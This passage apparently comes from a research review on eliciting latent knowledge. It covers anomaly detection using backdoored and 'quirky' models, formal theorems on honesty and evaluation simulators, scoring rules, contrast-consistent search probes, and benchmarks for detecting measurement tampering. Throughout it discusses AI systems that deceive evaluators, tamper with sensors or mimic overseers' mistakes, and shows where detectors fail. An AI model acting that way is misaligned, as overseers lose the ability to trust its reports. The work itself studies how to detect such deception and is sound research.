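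To use this difference, developers would look for an explanation that accounts for each sensor's reading separately on the new input but explains as little as possible of why the two agree. If the plan tampers with the sensors, the explanation can include the effect on the camera and the effect on the plate but omit the connection between them. The agreement remains unexplained, so the plan is suspicious. If the plan is a clever defence, the explanation must include the fact that the defence keeps the diamond safe, because neither reading can be explained without it. It must also include the link from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors, because that link explains the training data. Together, these fully explain the agreement, so the plan passes.

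Two sensors may not be enough to distinguish the diamond from a fake of the right weight, because the fake would also be a single object that affects both. The method would then need other facts to tell them apart. Christiano expects there to be many more such relationships in the real world. In 2022 the center had mostly set this remedy aside until it had a working definition of an explanation.

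### Experiments and the search for explanations

Christiano recommended several easier problems for experiments. The cleanest uses backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. Researchers would train a model to work normally on ordinary inputs but produce large numbers when a trigger is present, then test whether a detector can identify the triggered inputs. Another test uses a 100-by-100 Game of Life grid with two sensors. In training, the second sensor always fires exactly 200 steps after the first because one glider travels between them. The detector has to identify cases where two different gliders produce the same timing by coincidence.

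EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried something similar with language models. Its *MAD research update* describes training models to answer accurately when a prompt began with the name Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with Bob. A detector then had to recognize Bob-like behaviour without labelled examples of it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a post on the same work, reports that no mechanistic method consistently did better than simpler ones that use only the model's activations. Detectors usually did better when applied to whole batches of inputs together, and they did very well on many tasks but not all.

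These results are more encouraging for practical monitoring than for the original idea, because a detector that uses activations might succeed by detecting the name Bob in the prompt, without finding any difference in how the model reached its answer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), which also tested the method on these "quirky" models, concludes that it may work when the stakes are low but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

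The Alignment Research Center has concentrated on finding explanations. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, the center's current goal is to predict properties of a neural network's outputs by analysing how the network works. The predictions should be at least as accurate as estimates from running the network on random inputs. One intended application is mechanistic anomaly detection.

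*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former researcher at the center, argues that an explanation of limited size could leave out a model's plan to deceive its developers. Such an explanation has to focus on what matters most for the model's performance, and the plan may have no effect on performance in training. The method would have to cover such plans without wasting space on other details that are irrelevant to performance. A commenter who had since returned to the center replied that its answers to most such questions were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting.

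Christiano, who returned as the center's executive director in 2026, describes its programme in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising result of this kind. The second, which Christiano thinks is less likely than not, is that explaining what a neural network does is not much harder than training it to do it. Nobody can yet analyse how GPT-5.6 works well enough to predict how often it will solve a simple class of mathematics problems, so the only way to find out is to run it.

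Christiano gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks the center has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. The center now mainly plans to use explanations to predict how a model will behave in new situations, for example whether it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Christiano still thinks explanations could help define training objectives in terms of what causes the sensor readings, as the 2022 proposal intended. But the center has done little recent work on this, because without an explanation of why a diamond usually appears on camera, developers have nothing to compare a new forecast with.

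## Honesty in causal influence diagrams

Most candidate definitions don't formally define a central term, such as "knows" or "reason". Friedl and colleagues define honesty formally and prove that correct feedback alone cannot guarantee it. Their framework combines the predictor and the reporter into a single agent that observes part of the world and answers questions about it.

### The diagram

A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net whose arrows stand for causal influence and whose variables are of three kinds. Chance variables describe the environment, decision variables describe what the agent does, and utility variables give the score that training tries to maximize. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable's value before it decides. The diagram does not specify how the agent decides. A policy specifies this by giving the probability of each decision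 for every combination of values the agent might see.

In the paper's main example, an agent reads a weather report with three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed), receives a question Q, and gives an answer D. If Q asks for the temperature, the utility U is 1 when D equals the reported temperature and 0 otherwise. Another variable, Y, is whether the sun was shining, which is not in the report. Sunshine influences the measurements, so the agent can use them to make an informed guess about Y, but no arrow runs from Y to D.

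A variable is observable for an agent if it has an arrow into the agent's decision, and latent otherwise. In 1846, Neptune was latent for the astronomers who had inferred its position from the orbit of Uranus, and observable for Johann Galle once he had a good enough telescope. The developers have their own observables. Sunshine is latent for both the weather agent and its developers, and there is no arrow from Y to U either, because developers cannot score an answer against a fact they do not observe.

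The environment can also change, as a report might come from a hotter country or an instrument might break. Each such change replaces the probability rule for one or more variables and gives a new distribution. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from distributions to policies, and call it robustly capable if it returns the best possible policy for every distribution. For example, if a robustly capable agent's utility depends on readings from another station and it learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero, it stops repeating "no wind" and estimates the wind from the other measurements. No real system meets this standard, so the theorems describe an ideal that better training would approach.

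A training strategy consists of a utility function that depends only on what the developers observe, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent into a trained one. It solves ELK if the trained agent can answer questions about the environment, is robustly capable, and is honest.

### Truthful and honest answers

The definitions use two diagrams, one for the environment as it really is and one for the agent's own model of it. Let o stand for everything the agent observes, and let P_A be the probabilities in the agent's model. For a question about Y:

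- the answer D = y is truthful if and only if Y = y
- the answer D = y is honest if and only if P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ

An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. An agent is truthful or honest only if all its answers are, under every distribution.

A football referee can make an honest call that is not truthful. To decide whether a player is offside, the referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly signal offside and the referee follows them, the call is wrong, but nobody with the same information could have done better.

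A second referee believes the linesmen have taken bribes, although they are always right. In this referee's model, no arrow runs from the player's position to the linesmen's signal, so the referee learns nothing from the signal. Suppose the referee thought the player was 60% likely to be offside before the signal. The linesmen correctly signal onside, the referee's probability stays at 60%, and the referee calls offside. This call is also honest and false, this time because the referee's model is wrong. If the referee had lied and called the player onside, the answer would have been truthful but dishonest.

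Both diagrams must contain the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch. The correspondence map c then sends each variable to the one with the same name, and the honest agent is a direct translator that doesn't need to convert between ontologies.

Reporting only the best guess has odd results when there are many possible answers. Suppose the agent assigns 30% to the diamond being in the vault and 10% to each of seven places outside it. The honest answer to "Where is the diamond?" is "in the vault", because no other single place is as likely, but the honest answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" is "no". A vault owner who asked only the first question would be badly misinformed. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question can be a request for something else, such as a probability or an average, and that the definition would then have to change.

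### When honest answers are true

Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. First, the agent must be in a position to guess Y correctly, meaning that each possible observation makes one value the most likely and that value is almost always right. Second, the agent must be capable enough. The referee with fallible linesmen fails the first condition, and the suspicious referee fails the second.

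The proof relies on a theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. An agent's regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible. If an agent has low regret under a large enough set of changes to the environment, it must have learned an approximately correct causal model, and the errors in that model shrink in proportion to the regret.

Richens and Everitt show this by reconstructing the model from the agent's choices. Suppose, for example, that an agent scores a point for correctly saying whether a valve is open. Someone tells it that the valve has been forced open with probability q, and that otherwise nothing has changed. If the agent thinks the valve is normally open with probability p, its probability that the valve is open is now q + (1 − q)p, and its best answer switches from "closed" to "open" when this passes 50%. If the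 agent switches at q = 20%, p must be 37.5%. More complicated mixtures of changes reveal how the variables depend on each other.

The rest of the proof of Theorem 4.1 has three steps:

1. If the best guess is almost always right, then the true model gives it a probability of 1 for every observation that can occur.
2. The agent's probability for Y, given what it observes, differs from the true one by an error proportional to its regret.
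3. Once this error is below 50%, the agent gives the true value a probability above 50%, so its best guess is the true value.

For instance, if the error were at most 20 times the regret, a regret below 0.025 would be enough to keep the error below 0.5. The multiplier grows with the number of variables and the number of values each can take, and rare observations increase it further, so the regret could have to be very small in a realistic world.

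The theorem holds for almost all environments, excluding some finely tuned ones. It also requires that the best policy depend on how the environment behaves, and that the agent's decision not change the environment in ways that affect its score. The second requirement excludes the SmartVault's planner, though a reporter that only answers questions could meet it. Richens and Everitt also recover only the variables that influence the utility, so their theorem doesn't cover an agent's beliefs about facts that never affect its score.

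### Scoring honest answers

The theorem suggests rewarding true answers to get honest ones. This works even for an agent that cannot always know the truth, because giving the most likely answer earns the most points on average. The referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time expects 0.99 points for following them and 0.01 for contradicting them.

Statisticians have studied rewards like this, called proper scoring rules, for decades. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect the highest reward when they report the probabilities they believe. For example, under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports a probability r receives a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. Someone who believes that rain is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

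Friedl and colleagues want a single assertion instead of a list of probabilities, since language models usually answer with a single assertion. They cite Claudio Heinrich's 2014 proof that no scoring rule elicits the most probable value (the mode). However, that proof concerns continuous quantities, such as an exact temperature, while the variables in their formal framework are discrete.

Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, extended the result to continuous distributions with a single peak. Suppose one forecaster thinks the temperature is almost equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20 degrees, with a slight peak at 12. Another believes the same, except that the peak is at 18. A suitable rule would have to favour the answer "12" for the first forecaster and "18" for the second. As the peaks flatten, both beliefs approach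 the same flat distribution, so under that distribution the two answers must score equally well on average. Repeating the argument over many ranges shows that the score cannot depend on the answer.

Asking a forecaster for other statistics and calculating the mode from them fails too. This method works for the variance, which has no scoring rule of its own but can be calculated from two averages. But Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved that no finite list of such statistics, from a broad class that includes averages and quantiles, is enough to calculate the mode of a continuous quantity.

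Accepting approximate answers avoids the problem. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) explains that if an answer counts as right whenever it falls within a fixed distance of the outcome, the best answer is the midpoint of the most probable interval that extends that distance on each side. Approximation is unnecessary when the possible answers are a finite set of categories. *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* (Gneiting, 2017) shows that giving every wrong answer the same penalty elicits the most probable category, and that essentially no other scheme does.

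Developers therefore have little freedom in how they score answers. Suppose they deduct 9 points for failing to report tampering and 1 point for a false alarm. An agent that thinks tampering is 30% likely expects to lose 0.7 points by reporting it and 2.7 by denying it, so it reports tampering even though its best guess is that none occurred. The heavier penalty for missed tampering is a sensible precaution, but it would train the agent to be dishonest under this definition. If the developers asked for probabilities instead, they could apply their own caution afterwards.

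Even the right score would not solve ELK, because calculating it requires knowing Y, and the developers do not know the facts they most want to ask about. Scoring rules and similar mechanisms also assume that the agent's goals are fixed and that it receives the reward each time. In a second-price auction, for example, bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them, but only because the winner actually receives the item. A deployed model may receive no reward for an honest answer, so training has to give it goals that make it answer honestly without one.

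### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Training is ambiguous between a utility U and an alternative Ũ if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. The two utilities diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U. Lemma 1 shows that if both conditions hold, a training strategy that might produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions may produce one that pursues Ũ under other distributions. This failure is known as goal misgeneralization.

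The proof uses an agent that pursues Ũ optimally under every distribution. In training, its policies are also optimal for U, so the strategy might produce this agent. It does very badly on U under the distribution where the goals diverge.

To apply the lemma to ELK, Friedl and colleagues add a variable E for the evaluator's best guess about Y. The agent scores 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would believe is an evaluation simulator. This generalizes the human simulator, since the evaluator could also be a set of automated tests or another model.

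Theorem 5.1 shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent sees, the most likely value of E differs from the most likely value of Y. The score depends on matching E, so the optimal policy gives the most likely value of E, even though a capable agent has an accurate model and knows that another value of Y is more likely.

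This last step requires the agent to be capable under many distributions. An agent that does well only in training might share the evaluator's mistaken belief, in which case its answers would be just as wrong but honest.

Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who are always right in training but make mistakes under some other distribution. If the strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares a utility that rewards the most likely value of Y with one that rewards matching E. The two utilities agree throughout training because the feedback is perfect, but they differ where the evaluator errs. The theorem then follows from Lemma 1.

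### Counting code snippets

Invented numbers make the paper's example of an engineer who labels code easier to follow. Suppose the engineer labels all 10,000 training snippets correctly. The agent, which can detect every bug, then judges 1,000 new snippets, 100 of which contain subtle bugs that the engineer would miss.

| Agent | Training labels matched | New snippets judged correctly | New snippets on which the engineer would agree |
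|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Evaluation simulator | 10,000 | 900 | 1,000 |

The training labels give no reason to prefer either agent, as in Theorem 5.2. If the engineer also checked the new answers, the simulator would look better.

Now suppose 200 of the training snippets contain subtle bugs and the engineer labels them all "correct". Then only the simulator matches every label, as in Theorem 5.1.

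A bias has to be strong to count as learnable. If the engineer misses this kind of bug 40% of the time, unpredictably, the engineer labels about 120 of the 200 snippets "incorrect", and both agents do best to answer "incorrect" for all of them. If the engineer misses the bug 60% of the time, "correct" becomes the more common label, and the simulator matches about 120 labels, while the honest agent matches about 80. Below 50%, the mistakes would do harm only if the agent could tell which bugs the engineer would miss.

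### How far the impossibility goes

Theorem 5.2 is much narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that training may produce a simulator if the strategy is indifferent, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce either a simulator or an honest agent. Under that condition, they naturally cannot be certain of getting the honest one. The result is useful because it shows that perfect feedback does not remove the uncertainty, so something else has to favour honesty. Penalties on a reporter's complexity or inconsistency are attempts to do so, and the theorem does not rule them out.

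In practice, training methods favour some of the functions that fit their data over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* discusses evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. It also discusses earlier experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the weaker model's errors. This may happen because the true pattern is simpler for the strong model to represent than the weaker model's mistaken version of it. But the strong model keeps some of the errors, and is particularly likely to keep systematic ones such as flattery. These experiments show that training can have a helpful bias, but not that this bias would favour honesty where translation is complicated.

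Developers could also try to make the training data less ambiguous. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training in which a small share, α, of situations distinguishes the true goal from a proxy. Lemma 1 covers the case where α is zero. Suppose automated tests reveal subtle bugs in 10 of the 10,000 training snippets, and the developers correct the engineer's labels. An agent that imitates the engineer then matches only 9,990 labels, so it is no longer optimal, though training that stops at 99.9% accuracy might still produce it. An agent that imitates the engineer and the tests together matches all 10,000. Theorem 5.2 applies to this agent too, as long as there are bugs that neither the engineer nor the tests would catch.

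The theorem also does not cover methods that examine the agent's internals. These methods may have a world model to find, since *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that any sufficiently capable and general goal-directed agent must encode one in its activations and compute its policy from it. The argument does not provide a way to locate or read the model.

Behaviour in one environment is often not enough to identify an agent's beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI knows that treatment A succeeds in 40% of cases and treatment B in 60%, and how often each result occurs with each level of blood pressure. At least two causal models fit these facts exactly. They disagree about patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure:

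| Causal model | Success with treatment A | Success with treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 80% | 40% |

An honest AI would recommend B under the first model and A under the second, and its behavior before the second drug appeared would not reveal which recommendation to expect. The definition of honesty is precise once someone specifies the agent's model, but it gives no procedure for finding that model in a neural network.

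Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems that are not agents in the ordinary sense, such as the Scientist AI. They acknowledge that their assumptions are simplifications. Agents always make the best use of their models, so they never miss a conclusion for lack of computing time. Questions can ask only for the value of a variable, and everyone agrees which variable each question refers to. If nothing in the agent's model matched that variable, it would be unclear what counted as an honest answer.

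### Other formal accounts

Several works formalize related ideas with different assumptions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers an AI that learns from an evaluator who sees only part of what happens. It concerns what the AI does, not how it answers questions. For each policy, let J be its true average value, E⁺ the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates it, and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it. The value the evaluator perceives is then

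J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose training finds a policy that maximizes J_obs but not J, and the best policy does not maximize J_obs. The trained policy then has a lower J and a higher J_obs than the best policy, so it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. The paper calls the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the AI gives up real value to make its work look better. In an invented example, the best plan for guarding a vault is worth 10 but looks worth 7, because the owner can't see some of the precautions. Tampering with the camera is worth 2 but looks worth 9. Making a show of every precaution is worth 8 and looks worth 8. The owner would rate both of the worse plans above the best one.

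Under this theorem, one of the two failures must occur, whereas under Theorem 5.2 simulation only may occur. The difference is that here the evaluator's errors already affect the training reward, as in Theorem 5.1. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models the evaluator's beliefs in more detail and includes translations between ontologies, which Friedl and colleagues leave for future work.

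*Honest but Wrong* (2026) makes the same distinction between truth and honesty without using probabilities. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set, called a "belief base", that is separate from the actual state of affairs. Whether a statement is true depends on the actual state, so an agent can sincerely assert something false.

*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) counts a contribution to a conversation as honest if it gives the listener good reasons to trust the speaker to cooperate in the conversation's purpose. It rejects the view that honesty means reporting a best guess. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 51% chance that the diamond is safe. Saying "The diamond is safe" is honest under the best-guess definition, but an owner deciding whether to call the police would have good reason to feel misled. The cooperative definition handles this case better, but it is harder to turn into a training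 target because someone has to specify the purpose of each conversation and judge what serves it.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test that compares a model's stated probabilities with its choices. If the model believes those probabilities and chooses rationally, its choices should reveal nothing further about the facts. Suppose a model says that tampering is 70% likely in each of 200 cases, and raises an alarm in 100 of them. If tampering occurred in 90 of the cases with an alarm and 50 of the cases without one, the model's choices reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out, so it either does not believe those probabilities or does not choose rationally.

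An agent could fail this test if it answered as its evaluator would but acted on better information, even if its answers had matched every training label. Passing does not prove honesty, since a model that always makes the same choice passes no matter what probabilities it states. The test also requires researchers to eventually find out whether tampering occurred, so it can't directly check answers about tampering that nobody discovers.

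## Probes and the gap between belief and predicted speech

Most experiments on latent knowledge use language models, and the reporters they test are usually probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in a set of activations by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score. If the score is high for true sentences and low for false ones, the probe may be reading what the model takes to be true. A probe can only answer whether a sentence is true, but it raises the same problem as the SmartVault reporter.

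### Why language models are a hard case

The SmartVault's predictor forecasts video, which it could in principle do without modelling anyone's beliefs. A language model forecasts text, and what people write depends on what they believe. To continue an astrology column, for instance, the model has to predict what an astrologer would claim, true or not. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a line of research on how language models infer the beliefs and goals of whoever probably wrote a text. On this view, a chatbot's answers come from an assistant persona that later training has selected and refined.

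An activation that separates true sentences from false ones might track the truth, what the current speaker would say, or what most people believe. These all agree on "Paris is the capital of France" and on most other sentences that researchers can label with confidence. A probe that tracks what the model takes to be true is a direct translator for the single question of whether a sentence is true, while a probe that tracks someone's opinion is a simulator. The Scientist AI design has separate variables for a statement being true and for someone saying it, but ordinary language models have no such built-in separation.

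### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on people's labels may learn to predict people. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by using no labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It works as follows:

1. Write each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
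2. Record the model's activations for both texts.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word comes last.
4. Train a probe p, which gives each text a probability of being true, to minimize the average loss over all the questions.

The loss for one question is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

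The first term penalizes inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the square of the smaller probability, penalizes a lack of confidence. The second term would not work alone either, since a probe could satisfy it by calling both answers false. The table shows the loss for four pairs of probabilities.

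| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the method doesn't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could be used to identify the correct reading without labels.

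*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as classifying film reviews. The averages exclude one model because its training had covered nine of the datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own preferred answers after a correction for favouring one answer over the other. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

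Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The CCS probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations therefore still contained information about the right answers when its outputs had become less accurate.

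### Features that flip under negation

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, with h = 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a consistency term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though it reports only h.

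People's opinions flip under negation too. If Alice thinks cats are mammals, she agrees with "Yes" as the answer to "Are cats mammals?" and disagrees with "No". A perfect simulator of Alice's firm opinions would therefore have a loss of zero, however often she was wrong.

The theorem shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe might not be able to represent them, or training might tend to find a probe that tracks the truth instead. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They compared CCS with two other methods that use no labels: k-means clustering and principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most.

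In the first experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. All the unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on whether the review was positive, no better than guessing. Principal component analysis and k-means mostly detected the added word instead. So did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy, though the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

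The second experiment replaced the random word with the opinion of Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. The methods then reported Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review. In the third experiment, the prompt only implied her opinion on the new text, through examples in which she classified texts correctly, except that she always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, while the other two methods still gave the right one.

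Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation for the second result, which is that the probe might detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than what Alice believes. The third experiment is less open to this objection. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all their experiments, so the information was present, but the unsupervised methods did not reliably select it.

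*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses prominent distractions by adjusting the normalization step to account for clusters in the activations. This could help with a planted word like "Banana", but it is less likely to help with a simulated speaker's beliefs, which vary from statement to statement as the truth does.

Burns had replied differently, suggesting that a model has only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text on the internet.

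### Standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for treating an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires a probe to be right about things the model should know. Researchers can check this only on settled facts, where the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online or that most Westerners believe. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained on labelled sentences. On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the sentences contained "not".

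*Coherence* requires the probe's readings to be logically consistent with each other. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. They don't need to know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd to know that exactly one of the two is true. But CCS already relies on a form of coherence that many things besides belief satisfy.

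*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. Without it, a probe would be little use on questions nobody can label. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on, and also worked well on the other four.

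*Use* requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output. Suppose researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, that is evidence it was using the belief. Ying and colleagues ran a similar test on a smaller Llama model with 1,024 factual questions. They added truth directions to the model's computation and measured how strongly it preferred the right answer to a wrong one. Directions specific to one domain increased the preference slightly on average, while a direction that worked across all the domains reduced it. The direction that did best on uniformity therefore did badly on use in this test, though the effects were small.

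A simulator could also meet all four standards. A feature that tracks what well-informed people believe would be accurate on settled facts, fairly coherent, and uniform across subjects. It would also meet the standard of use, because a model would likely use it to predict what such people write. The standards can rule out superficial features, but on ordinary test data they can't distinguish the model's beliefs from an accurate representation of expert opinion.

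### A model that errs on cue

To separate a model's knowledge from its output, researchers can train it to give wrong answers in a known way. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, training models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice but make systematic errors when it names Bob. They trained eight models on each of 12 datasets, for 96 in total. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In a geography task, he thinks a city is in the Northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

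In the main test, researchers train a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, then apply it to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The training labels don't determine whether the probe should learn to track the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same when Alice is in the prompt and differ only when Bob is.

Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful probe each method recovered:

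(AUROC of the probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor, 0.53, is the average score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, is the average score of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method, a supervised probe that compared the activations for both possible answers, scored 0.79 and recovered about 75% of the gap between them. When the questions for Bob were no harder than those used in training, the best method recovered 89%.

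Probes on middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best probe. Choosing the layer this way requires no labels for Bob's questions.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. This is discouraging because the main attraction of an unsupervised method is that it can learn from questions nobody can label.

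These results are strong evidence against one kind of simulator, a probe that predicts what the model is about to say. But Alice's answers are also the correct answers, and the same training taught each model to answer as both Alice and Bob. A probe that tracked what Alice would say, even when Bob was speaking, would get the same score as one that tracked the truth.

### Tampering with measurements

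The closest experimental match to the SmartVault comes from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). In each of its four datasets, a model learns to predict several measurements meant to show whether the outcome is good. A "trusted" set contains only cases that people understand well enough to rule out tampering. An "untrusted" set includes some cases where every measurement looks good but the outcome is bad, which Roger and colleagues call fake positives. Real positives are cases where the measurements and the outcome are all good.

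The vault in the first dataset is a short Python program. It starts with a list containing a Diamond object, and sections of code labelled "protector" and "robber" then change the list or its surroundings. Three measurements check the highest shine in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector's code puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list and rewrites the other two measurements so that they always pass. The robber's code then removes the last item, the diamond, and all three measurements still pass.

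The training data has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives. The detector gets no labels showing which are which. The test measures how often it scores a random real positive above a random fake one. A reporter that only repeated the result of the measurements would do no better than chance, because that result is the same in both cases.

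One method trains a probe to recognize cases where the measurements disagree, since this often means that someone tampered with only some of them. The probe is meant to also recognize tampering that succeeds completely. Another method first removes from the activations the direction that separates good measurements from bad ones. It then trains a probe on the trusted cases, so the probe has to rely on some other difference between them, perhaps whether the diamond is there.

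| Dataset | What the detector must determine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still in the list | Four methods beat the simple baselines. |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really meets its profit target | The probe for disagreement did best, but was far from perfect. |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a stated condition | The probe for disagreement beat the baselines, but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers. |
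| Function correctness | Whether a program that passes its tests is correct | No method clearly beat the baselines. |

For the diamond dataset, the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close the four methods came to a probe trained on the true answers. The failure on function correctness is also hard to interpret, because the models were poor at predicting the test results. The last two datasets contain no cases where a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence, which may have disadvantaged the probe for disagreement.

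The diamond dataset is easier than the SmartVault in two important ways. The program explicitly refers to a "Diamond", so there is little ontology mismatch. Roger and colleagues also wrote the tampering themselves, rather than using a planner to search for programs that would fool the detector.

### Truth probes in current models

Research in 2025 and 2026 has confirmed that supervised probes can separate true statements from false ones in many language models, but it has undermined the idea that every model has a single truth direction that almost any set of labelled facts would reveal. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) challenges the assumption that all models have such a direction, though it finds that a simple supervised probe is enough where a model represents truth distinctly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that truth directions are reliable mainly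 when a model only has to recall a fact, and become unreliable when it has to compute and store intermediate results, as it would to work out what a long plan does to a vault.

Ying and colleagues found two kinds of lying that their factual probes could hardly detect, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One was sycophancy. They asked a model a science question, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. This label is questionable, because an honest model might change its mind after hearing from someone with a doctorate in the subject. In some of the probes' apparent failures, the model's best guess may therefore really have changed.

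The second kind came from a prompt that told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Here, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because those statements went against what the user expected. Under this rule, a probe that tracked truth would score near 0, and one that tracked compliance with the prompt would score near 1. A score near the middle suggests the factual probes did not cleanly track either.

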